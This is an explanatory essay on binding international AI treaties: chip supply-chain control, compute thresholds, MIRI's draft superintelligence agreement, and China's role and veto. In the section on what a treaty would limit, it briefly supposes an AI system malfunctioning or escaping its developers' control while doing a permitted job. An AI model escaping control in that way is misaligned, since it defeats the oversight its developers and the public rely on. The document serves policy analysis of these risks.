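# Whether binding international AI rules should include China, and the national security objections to them

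## What a binding AI regime is, and which states control the resources it would rest on

Governments could limit the most capable artificial intelligence by treaty, much as they have limited chemical weapons. Such a treaty would work only if certain states signed it, possibly including China. The governments whose signatures matter most hold back partly because they regard AI as a source of power. An American executive order in the Federal Register (2025) made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", with national security among the reasons. A government that sees AI this way gives up some of that power when it accepts a cap, and may get nothing in return if a rival keeps developing the technology. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of AI diplomacy from an American think tank, finds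 that companies as well as states have powerful incentives to resist global regulation, since both are competing for the rewards of AI.

### Binding rules, declarations and promises

A binding AI regime is a set of international rules on AI that member states are legally required to follow, with some means of checking and enforcing them. Lawyers call such rules hard law, and anything looser soft law. In *International law and advanced AI*, Baker (2024) reviewed the previous year's international initiatives and classed most of them as soft law.

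The European Union's AI Act is binding law. It bans some uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and companies that break its rules face fines. But it is the law of one bloc rather than a treaty between rivals, and its national security exemption leaves military and intelligence uses outside the rules. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments including China's signed at a summit in Britain in November 2023, is not legally binding. It sets out shared concerns about AI and an intention to work together through existing bodies.

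Voluntary commitments require even less of governments, because companies make them. Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that technology executives signed an accord on AI on 29 September 2026, the same day as the executive order. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) relays a description of the accord as a "morally binding" self-regulation pact, but courts do not enforce moral obligations.

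The American government currently prefers this kind of arrangement. The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, a June 2026 order set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can show the government certain new models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, and it expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Since the government will not license its own companies, it is not close to accepting limits by treaty.

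Membership matters far more for a binding rule than for a declaration. A declaration can have a large, loose membership because a signatory that ignores it does the others little harm. Under a binding limit, every state that complies forgoes something that a state outside can still pursue. Treaties bind states, but private companies build nearly all frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Baker thinks the most likely solution is for each member state to write the treaty's limits into its domestic law. He also mentions placing duties directly on corporations, but international law seldom does that, and states would probably still have to enforce them.

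### What a treaty would limit, and two meanings of one word

Baker sorts possible controls by whether they apply to particular uses of AI, to the development of AI systems, or to the industrial inputs that development needs. Rules on uses are the simplest, but they do little about a system that malfunctions or escapes its developers' control while doing a permitted job. People who worry chiefly about such failures want rules that also cover development.

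An unusually detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would stop progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks, until developers can build it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit whose researchers regard such AI as a threat to human survival.

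Since September 2026 the US government has used "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general, while the one-word "superintelligence" keeps its older and much narrower meaning. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that federal agencies must use the new term in letters, reports and policy documents. The legal definition has not changed, so a program that sorts post counts as SI if it counted as AI before. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. A treaty on superintelligence would have to specify which of the two meanings it covered.

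### Why compute is the usual target

Nobody knows how much training it takes to produce a dangerous system. Scher and colleagues therefore set a deliberately cautious limit on compute, the computing work that goes into training or running an AI, which engineers can count in single arithmetical operations, or FLOP. Their draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. The ceiling is low by industry standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

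Counting operations requires monitoring the chips that perform them. Baker argues for controlling chips because inspectors can count them and track where they go, and suppliers can refuse to sell them. Data and algorithms are much harder to control. An algorithm fits on a memory stick, and no government can recall an open-weight model once its developer has released the trained parameters for anyone to download and run.

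Outsiders can roughly estimate the world's stock of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* draws on earnings reports, company disclosures and press coverage, and puts the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives 17.1 million and reports that capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, chips more than a year old supply less than a third of the world's capacity. A regime that tracked only new chips, starting at the factory, would therefore cover most of the total within about a year, though the older stock would still be large enough to matter.

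Scher and colleagues would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 used efficiently performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them would need about two years to reach the 10²⁴ ceiling but only a week to reach 10²², the threshold for seeking approval. The limit on clusters would therefore strongly impede the largest training runs but do little to stop runs between those two thresholds.

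Scher and colleagues concede in their draft that compute has another weakness as a target, because improving algorithms let a fixed number of operations yield a more capable model each year. They therefore add restrictions on research, which they would check through interviews and whistleblowers, among other means. Verification, the methods by which members check that others keep an agreement, is more reliable for hardware than for research.

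### The chip supply chain, step by step

Key resources are the inputs needed to build the most capable AI at scale, above all advanced chips and the equipment that makes them. Some governments already restrict them through export controls, which are national rules that forbid the sale of listed goods, software or services abroad or require a license for it. These rules have an effect because only a few firms can do the work at several steps of production.

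American companies dominate AI chip design. According to *Ranked*, a data graphic from Voronoi, Nvidia accounted for 65.5% of the AI computing capacity that the main designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025. Google accounted for a little over a fifth, AMD and Amazon for about 5% each, and China's Huawei for about 3%.

**Lithography machines** print circuit patterns onto silicon, and the most advanced chips need machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. This step in the supply chain depends more completely on one firm than any other step does. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, according to supply chain notes published with a model treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, the companion to a 2025 book that argues for halting the development of superintelligence.

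Nvidia and its competitors own no factories for their advanced chips and hire a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. TSMC of Taiwan took a record 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) gives South Korea's Samsung 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%. These figures include chips for phones, cars and other products, so they understate TSMC's share of AI chip production. *If Anyone Builds It* puts TSMC's share of the most advanced processors at around 90%, and Stanford HAI finds that TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. Most of these AI chips come from a generation of production lines that perhaps two or three plants in the world can run.

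Most advanced chips come from Taiwan, which could not easily sign a treaty in its own name because China claims the island as its territory and most governments do not recognise it as a state.

An AI processor needs stacks of very fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), beside it, or it sits idle waiting for data. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%, according to The Korea Herald's *Samsung narrows gap with SK hynix in HBM market in Q2* (2026). Samsung may have since overtaken SK hynix. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reported an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein, based on export statistics, that Samsung's HBM sales in the third quarter were $8.7 billion and SK hynix's were $7.6 billion. Both companies are South Korean, so which one leads hardly matters for a treaty.

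**Packaging** joins the processor and its memory stacks into one working unit. TSMC does much of this for the chips it makes. Market shares for AI packaging alone are harder to establish than for foundries or memory.

The finished chips go into data centres that hold thousands of them. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country.

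| Step | Leading firms | Home | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia; Google | United States | 65.5%; about 22% of AI compute shipped, Q4 2025 | Voronoi |
| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands | Only maker | If Anyone Builds It |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | 72.5% of foundry revenue, Q2 2026 | Focus Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix; Samsung | South Korea | 50%; 33% of revenue, Q2 2026 | The Korea Herald |
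| Packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | No comparable figure | |
| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | United States | 71% of AI compute owned, Q4 2025 | Epoch AI |

The United States leads at both ends of the chip supply chain but not in lithography or fabrication, so it could not run a chip-based regime without other states, including the Netherlands and South Korea. Both are middle powers, meaning states other than the United States and China with real economic or technical weight.

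### China's place in the chain and in AI

China ranks second in AI but is a minor producer of the hardware it runs on. China and the United States account for nearly all the estimated compute that has gone into frontier models, based on the selection of notable models in *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that the leading Chinese company was around six months behind the American leaders. Epoch AI estimates that in May 2025 China had 15% of the world's capacity in large clusters of AI chips, while the United States had about three-quarters. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's current share of AI compute at around 11%, but it measures compute by electrical power, so the two figures do not show a decline. China's position is weaker further up the supply chain. Its largest foundry, SMIC, is third in the world, no Chinese firm is among the three leading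 makers of high-bandwidth memory, and Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

### Parties and non-parties

In an AI regime based on controlling chips, joining would affect a state's trade as well as its legal obligations. Under the model treaty on If Anyone Builds It, firms in states that have joined (parties) may sell AI chips to other parties, and these sales are approved by default because inspectors will monitor the chips wherever they go. The firms may not sell AI chips to states that have not joined (non-parties), which gives those states a reason to join.

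The model treaty is stricter about the machines that make chips, with no presumption of approval even for parties. A factory can produce chips for much longer than the few years a chip stays useful. The drafters fear that a state could join, build its own supply chain with imported equipment and then withdraw. This would shorten its breakout time, which is the time a country needs to reach the forbidden capability after abandoning an agreement.

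Non-parties could still rent computing power over the internet from data centres in party states, under monitoring. According to the notes to the model treaty, parties could close that route too, and could even stop non-parties from using AI models remotely. If China joined on these terms, it could buy advanced chips but would have to accept inspection of how it used them. If it stayed out, it would have to rely on its own chips, smuggled chips and whatever access the parties left open.

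## The argument that only a few states need to be bound

Any non-party, not just China, would lose access to new AI chips and to the machines that make them. Some supporters of a binding regime conclude that if a country can get the means to build frontier AI only from treaty members, it hardly matters whether that country signs. They argue that negotiators can therefore concentrate on a handful of governments instead of nearly 200.

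### The premises and what they require

Set out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can build frontier AI without certain resources, above all advanced chips in large numbers.
2. A few states control the supply of those resources.
3. Those states can deny the resources to everyone else.
4. So a treaty that binds those few states binds everyone in effect.

The argument holds only if chips are necessary for building dangerous systems. They are necessary under the present method, in which developers train very large models on thousands of chips at once. The argument would fail if a new method needed far less computing, and Scher and colleagues admit that their draft treaty would not be robust to such a method. Chip controls also come too late once a dangerous model's weights have been released, because running a model takes far less computing than training it.

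A government controls a step in the AI chip supply chain if buyers have no supplier outside its jurisdiction. Every chip has to pass through every step, so a government that controls one of them can stop production. Without ASML's lithography machines, a country cannot make the most advanced chips, however good its other factories are. If firms in two countries can do the same step, both governments have to block sales. A South Korean ban on selling high-bandwidth memory to non-parties, for example, would achieve little if America's Micron filled the orders.

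Denying computing power to non-parties would require strict controls for years. The controlling states would have to restrain their own exporters, catch smugglers and monitor how foreign customers use rented computing power. They would also need a way to deal with the chips that non-parties already own, which an export ban cannot recall.

The conclusion holds only "in effect" because a treaty creates no legal duties for a state that has not agreed to it. A non-party would remain legally free to build frontier AI but would lack the means. The controlling states also have to accept the limits themselves. If they denied chips to everyone else while their own companies kept racing, they would have fewer competitors, but the most capable projects would continue.

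Scher and colleagues estimate how much time a halt would gain if it covered only the leading states and nobody enforced it elsewhere. An American pause alone might gain six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause might gain a couple of years before a developer in a third country did. The argument therefore depends at least as much on denying resources to others as on restraint by the leading states.

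### MIRI's answer on states that stay out

Critics object that countries outside a halt would race ahead, and that careful governments would foresee this and refuse to sign. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and his colleagues work, has published the fullest reply. Its 2025 paper on artificial superintelligence (ASI), *Would ASI development in non-party states undermine a nonproliferation agreement?*, concedes that one reckless project in one non-party could make everyone else's restraint worthless, and that a partial halt slows the most careful developers first. MIRI proposes making such a project nearly impossible anywhere, while giving non-parties reasons to join.

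The argument relies mainly on denying advanced AI chips to countries outside the treaty. If the coalition included the United States, China and their close allies, MIRI thinks that outsiders would have almost no chance of making the most advanced chips themselves. The chips they already owned would break down or become obsolete, but this would take years, and a non-party with a large stock would be dangerous in the meantime. MIRI therefore considers it vital that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join. This increases the number of states that a treaty must bind, since a country can own many chips without making any.

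The main reward for joining is supervised access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work. Poorer members would also get technical help and a discount on monitoring costs. The access is valuable because members could keep running existing AI models, whereas a country without many chips could not run the best ones at a competitive cost.

Members would also ban imports of AI services from non-parties. Companies in non-party states would not bear the costs of inspection, so they could undercut companies that did. The companies being undercut would press their governments to leave or never to join. An import ban would remove some of that pressure. It would hurt outside companies most if the United States and China were both members, because they would lose their customers in both countries.

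Some of the obligations would apply to people and organisations, wherever they were. Members would make it illegal for them to fund, host, supervise, teach, publish or equip banned research in any country. A researcher who moved to a non-party to continue it would risk arrest. Members would discourage people with sensitive knowledge from travelling to rogue states, and would pay former AI developers to take up safer research. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, as a precedent for such payments. It kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. The threat of arrest is weaker than the offer of a job, because it does little to deter someone who never intends to go home.

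If all this failed, the coalition would act against the project itself, first with sanctions, then with cyber operations, and finally by seizing or disabling the hardware. The draft treaty allows military action as a last resort and forbids annexing territory. Members would promise not to treat such action as aggression, but a non-party would not have made that promise. At this last stage, the coalition's power to bind outsiders depends heavily on who they are, because a small country might have no way to respond, while a nuclear-armed one could retaliate.

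MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) explains why the institute does not rely on deterrence. Some governments and companies may want superintelligence so much that no threat would put them off, so the coalition has to make building it impossible. The paper compares the coalition with wartime alliances between rivals, such as the one between the Western powers and the Soviet Union, and notes that the Second World War cost the United States over 40% of its yearly output at the peak. MIRI expects a halt to cost much less, but the comparison shows how frightened governments would have to be to form such a coalition. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) still rests the case on the judgement that superhuman AI built anywhere with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. A government that doubts this has little reason to pay for years of blocking such projects, let alone to bomb a data centre.

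### The problems MIRI concedes

MIRI worries about talent flight because so few people can advance frontier AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. If even a few of them moved to a country outside the agreement, its projects would benefit disproportionately. Without chips they could not train a frontier model, but they could look for algorithms that need fewer chips. MIRI accepts that such progress could eventually cancel the coalition's computing advantage, though it thinks this would take a country short of chips many years.

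A member could also cheat by moving its banned research to a non-party, where inspectors could not see it. Even the possibility would make members suspicious of each other. Members would therefore have to pay to monitor every non-party, including those with no ambitions in AI. The cost would be highest at the beginning, when there are many countries to monitor and few members to share the work. It would be especially heavy for countries with small economies and less intelligence capacity. MIRI proposes that large economies join first and carry most of the early cost.

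The most serious problem involves the members' own chips. A state might rush to build superintelligence if it believed it could succeed before anyone stopped it. Other governments would probably try to sabotage the project. If they doubted that sabotage would work, and had chips of their own, they might abandon the treaty and race as well. Chip denial cannot prevent this, because the states that control the chips are best placed to join the race.

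### How many chips a non-party would need

A rough calculation shows how far chip denial can reach. A training run of 10²⁶ operations reasonably represents today's frontier. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported that most of the models the American company Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer operations. The largest models may have used more.

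An H100 chip has a rated speed of 989 trillion operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. If a training run achieves half that speed, each chip performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or roughly 1.6 × 10²² a year. A run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore need about 6,300 chips running for a year. Sixteen chips, the most that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored in one place, would take about 400 years.

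| Size of training run (operations) | H100-class chips needed to finish in a year | Time on 16 chips | Price of the chips in column two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 63 | 4 years | $2 million |
| 10²⁵ | 630 | 40 years | $20 million |
| 10²⁶ | 6,300 | 400 years | $200 million |
| 10²⁷ | 63,000 | 4,000 years | $2 billion |

The prices assume that 16 chips cost about $500,000, as they did in 2025, and leave out buildings and electricity. Scher and colleagues assume lower-precision arithmetic, which roughly doubles each chip's speed and halves the chip counts, times and prices.

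A small state that is outside the agreement and has only a few dozen chips is no threat at the scale of today's frontier, even if it runs them for a long time. It would need thousands of chips. Plenty of governments and companies could find the $200 million to buy them, so only the sellers' refusal would stop it, as the few-states argument claims.

But 6,300 chips is also few enough for sellers to lose track of. The world's stock is more than 15 million H100-equivalents, so a leak of about one chip in 2,400 would be enough for a 10²⁶ run. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that pace, it ships enough for such a run every seven hours. A regime would also have to watch a great many owners besides the leading developers, which Epoch AI estimates together probably use less than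 half of the world's AI compute.

A cluster of 6,300 chips would also be hard to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres of around 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. A state outside the agreement that was willing to wait six years could complete the same run with about 1,000 chips.

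How well denying chips to non-parties protects others depends on how much computing it takes to train a dangerous model, which is unknown. If a run of 10²⁴ operations could produce something dangerous, a non-party would need only 63 chips for a year, and inspectors might never find them. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) worried that if leading models need as little computing as Kaplan's figures suggest, unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to matter. More efficient algorithms would further reduce the number of chips needed. The calculation therefore supports the argument well for small countries trying to match today's largest training runs, but much less well if smaller runs become dangerous.

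### What nuclear supplier controls achieved

People who argue that suppliers can hold back the rest of the world usually cite nuclear weapons. MIRI calls the effort to limit their spread "mostly successful". Knox and Squassoni (2021) count only nine countries with nuclear weapons. Several others gave up secret programmes, and South Africa dismantled about half a dozen finished weapons. Export controls helped. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device, using plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts sales of equipment and materials that buyers could divert to weapons.

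Yet the suppliers did not do this alone. According to Knox and Squassoni, most observers consider the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 pivotal. It had 57 members at the end of 1970 and has 191 today. Nearly every country without nuclear weapons has therefore promised not to acquire them, so the nuclear record is weak evidence that binding a few suppliers is enough. The exceptions are not encouraging either, since India, Pakistan and Israel never signed and all built the bomb, while North Korea signed, left and built one too.

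Pakistan's nuclear programme combined two of the problems that MIRI fears. It needed to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, usually by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch contractor to the European enrichment industry, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan in the 1970s. Pakistan then bought many of the parts from foreign firms.

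Advanced chips should be easier to deny to a country than centrifuges. Pakistan built an enrichment plant despite being poor, whereas modern AI chips require machines that only one company makes.

However, a trained AI model is much harder to contain than enriched uranium. Each bomb needs its own uranium, so suppliers who fail to stop one shipment can still stop the next. A trained model is a file, and anyone who steals or downloads it can copy it without repeating the training. The computing needed to train a model of a given capability also keeps falling, whereas physics fixes how much enrichment a given quantity of bomb-grade uranium takes.

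A halt on superintelligence would have to succeed more completely than nuclear controls ever have. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised five nuclear powers, and the world has so far survived four more. Scher and colleagues regard a single superintelligence built outside their proposed treaty as comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange, so by their standard even one state acquiring the technology, as Pakistan acquired nuclear weapons, would be a catastrophe. They would also allow no equivalent of the five recognised powers, so the United States and China would have to give up the technology too. Nuclear suppliers never required nearly as much of themselves.

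### Whether China is one of the few

The United States and its allies founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group together with the Soviet Union, their rival. In the same period they used another body, CoCom, to keep sensitive goods, including semiconductors, from the Soviet bloc. People who accept the few-states argument can take either body as their model for China, because the argument doesn't settle whether China is a controlling state.

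The argument depends heavily on what "control" means. If a state controls a resource when others cannot do without its exports, China has a weak claim to control chips, since American companies build frontier AI without Chinese processors or lithography machines, and the Netherlands matters more. The supplier states could bind themselves and treat China like any other outsider. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement to withhold advanced chips from countries that do not comply with international safeguards, and that agreement could start this way.

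A state could also count as controlling if it could keep building frontier AI after everyone else had refused to supply it. China is the obvious candidate, because it has its own chip designers and foundries and already owns a great deal of hardware. Even a tenth of the world's stock would be over 200 times what a 10²⁶ run needs. Under this definition, a treaty without China would leave out one of the states that the argument requires it to bind. MIRI's claim that outsiders could not make state-of-the-art hardware assumes that China is in the coalition, so it doesn't support starting without China.

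## The case for China as a founding member

China has enough chips, researchers and capable models to keep building advanced AI whether or not it signs a treaty. Supporters of making China a founding member of a binding regime therefore argue that a halt without it would hold back the United States and let China catch up.

### The catch-up argument

If some countries stop developing frontier AI and everyone else continues at the same pace, the halt delays progress at the frontier only until the best developer outside it catches up. Scher and colleagues estimate that this would take six months for an American halt and a couple of years for a joint halt with China, which implies that Chinese membership makes a halt about four times as useful. An American government that paused alone would soon have to choose between resuming without a lead and letting a Chinese company move ahead. If it foresaw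 that choice, it probably wouldn't pause at all.

A slowdown would also use up the lead, but more slowly. At half its normal speed, the United States would lose a six-month lead in a year, and at nine-tenths, in five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of AI safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. If that means the United States moves 2% slower, the lead would last 25 years. The catch-up argument is therefore strong against a one-sided halt but weak against ordinary regulation. PauseAI, a campaign group that wants frontier development to stop, accepts the argument against a one-sided halt and mainly asks for an international pause under a treaty that China also signs.

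Assuming an equal pace probably favours the follower too much. A country in second place can copy the leader's methods, but would have to find its own way once the leader stopped. Scher and colleagues also admit that nobody knows how long it would take to get from today's frontier to superintelligence. China would need six months to draw level, but building something far more dangerous could take much longer.

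China would not need an enormous workforce to continue developing advanced AI. Scher and colleagues counted the people credited on several leading models and found 199 for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Qwen3 and 168 for Kimi K2, all Chinese models. DeepSeek-V3 was close to the state of the art in August 2025.

The same reasoning weakens the case for trying to win the race instead. Gwern, in *winning arms races*, asks what good it does to reach human-level AI a year or two before China and then stand by while China catches up. A lead, like a halt, is temporary unless the leader stops its rival by force or by agreement. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Scher says that a plan to race ahead of China leaves perhaps a couple of months to solve every safety problem.

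Even if these arguments are right, China could sign a few years later instead of at the start. Supporters of founding membership answer that waiting makes an agreement harder to reach. Scher and colleagues think large secret government AI facilities probably don't exist yet, but governments may build them once they see what is at stake. They also expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly every other state, while an American coalition facing a Chinese rival might not.

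### The draft agreement

In the draft that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, an Executive Council initially has two members, the United States and China. The council sets policy and the budget, approves special inspections and appoints a Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once. Under the council, a Coalition Technical Body tracks chips, monitors training and decides which research is too dangerous. The two council members fund the regular budget.

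The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. To prevent it, the draft limits training runs by size:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Above 10²³, for further training of a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |

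Older models have a separate limit because 50 to 100 of them had already passed 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Governments cannot recall the open-weight ones, but they can stop developers from making large improvements to them. Runs that need approval may use only methods on an approved list. The Technical Body can make exceptions, even above the ceiling, for work it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

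Each government would have 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in its territory and move it into a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they are, and owners would keep their chips.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations now would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer have to get permission. The draft therefore restricts research into much better training methods for general-purpose AI and into ways of spreading training across many small sites. It also restricts work on more powerful AI chips and better ways of making them. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

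A member may withdraw if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, wording taken from older arms control treaties. It must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or permanently disable them. After it leaves, the other members may still act against it if it tries to build superintelligence.

These terms go further than those of earlier treaties, but they might not restrain a determined state. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention stronger options, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters.

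Scher and colleagues concede that neither government is worried enough to sign such an agreement today. They sketch a gradual route to it, starting with a joint declaration and a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. The governments would then give notice of major training runs, and later test verification together.

### Why only two governments decide

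One reason for the small council is that the training limits may need to change quickly as AI improves, and two governments can agree on a change faster than fifteen. The other is that the United States and China are so powerful that, according to Scher and colleagues, no agreement can work unless both accept it. The council can add members, but MIRI's summary describes it as "initially and perhaps ultimately" just these two.

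*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier model treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a broader design. Its 15-member council includes the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. Each member has one vote, and a majority decides nearly everything, including inspections. China would be a founder under that design too, but the other members could outvote either China or the United States.

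The two-member council creates a problem with the middle powers. Chip controls depend on the Netherlands and South Korea, yet neither would have a vote. They could suggest amendments and join discussions if invited, but the council could ignore their suggestions. An amendment takes effect once the council's members agree, so Washington and Beijing could change other countries' obligations without those countries' consent. A country that objected could leave only by giving up its advanced chipmaking equipment. For South Korea, that would include the machines that make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. Middle powers might well demand seats before they signed, and each new seat would give another government the power to block decisions.

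Taiwan would not have to sign the agreement. It is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, which China would have to tolerate if it sat on the council.

### A treaty that pauses development only when auditors find danger

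A less drastic treaty would still need China. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty in which crossing a compute threshold triggers audits instead of a ban. AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models, would examine a model several times during its development. Other auditors would check the developer's security and management. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, the government concerned would have to ensure that development paused. The treaty would ideally cover both military and civilian models.

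Scholefield and colleagues leave the threshold to the institutes. The proposals they reviewed set theirs anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range.

The conditional treaty differs from the draft by Scher and colleagues mainly in that, when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, it lets training continue unless the auditors find a reason to stop it. Members would therefore give up much less, but they would also get less protection, because testing is still unreliable. Britain's own institute has said that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

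The two proposals agree on membership. Scholefield and colleagues write that the parties "would need to include the US and China" for the treaty to be effective. They report that PauseAI puts the United States and China first and the European Union next. Other researchers doubt that any treaty is feasible soon, partly because American, Chinese and European policies differ so much.

The review also found a practical obstacle in China's lack of an official AI safety institute in early 2025, although five Chinese institutions together did similar work. Beijing would have to decide which of them could halt a Chinese company's model. Institutes may be able to do their deepest testing only on models developed in their own country, so other governments would have to accept the Chinese body's findings and would want to know how independent it was.

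### What each side would gain and give up

China's clearest gain would be that the United States stopped pulling ahead. This argument reappeared in July 2026 with Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, the American nonprofit behind the widely read scenario AI 2027. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan starts with a joint regime under which the United States and China would raise a shared limit on AI capabilities at the same rate. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the plan, argues that Beijing might agree because China, like America, has reasons to fear uncontrolled AI, and because China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would favour it.

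Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, however, the United States and China would be tied in models but not in hardware. If the agreement collapsed and the United States still had its May 2025 fivefold advantage in large AI clusters, it could finish a given training run in roughly a fifth of the time China would need. As a member, China could buy more foreign chips, but the research restrictions would hinder its efforts to make better ones itself, and it would need American consent to import chipmaking equipment. China would be accepting long-term dependence on foreign suppliers, which may be a greater sacrifice than giving up the race for superintelligence.

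In return, China would have equal authority over the world's AI rules. Chinese inspectors would help decide which medium-sized training runs could go ahead in American data centres, and both governments would receive everything the Technical Body learned.

The United States would be able to stop without being overtaken, and would gain a view into Chinese data centres and Chinese help in restraining other countries. It would give up its lead, which Scher and colleagues list as a drawback, and would risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors. The research restrictions would also be legally awkward. American law already treats some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, but Scher explains that the courts have never settled whether that is constitutional.

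Some analysts want the United States to keep its AI lead over China for now. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a guest post on the blog Noahpinion, recommends extending it to gain negotiating leverage and time to manage the risks. This argument is as much about when to include China as whether to, because the leverage is useful only if Washington is eventually willing to trade some of its lead for Chinese concessions.

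The bargain's appeal to each government depends on how dangerous it believes superintelligence to be. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that a reckless government might race if it saw a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. The page argues that the real odds are far worse, so any government that understood them would want to sign. A government that believes the milder odds has much less reason to give up a lead or the hope of gaining one.

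### Whether China would have a veto

The obvious objection to founding membership is that it would let Beijing block the enforcement of rules meant to restrain it. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, it would. The council acts only by consensus, and either member can overrule the Technical Body. The effect of a veto depends on what happens when the two governments disagree:

| Decision | Result of a disagreement |
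|---|---|
| Allow a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | The run cannot start |
| Raise the 10²⁴ ceiling | The ceiling stays |
| Lower the ceiling | An emergency cut lapses after 30 days |
| Sell chipmaking equipment to a member | No sale |
| Inspect a suspected secret site | No inspection |
| Find that a member broke the rules | No finding |

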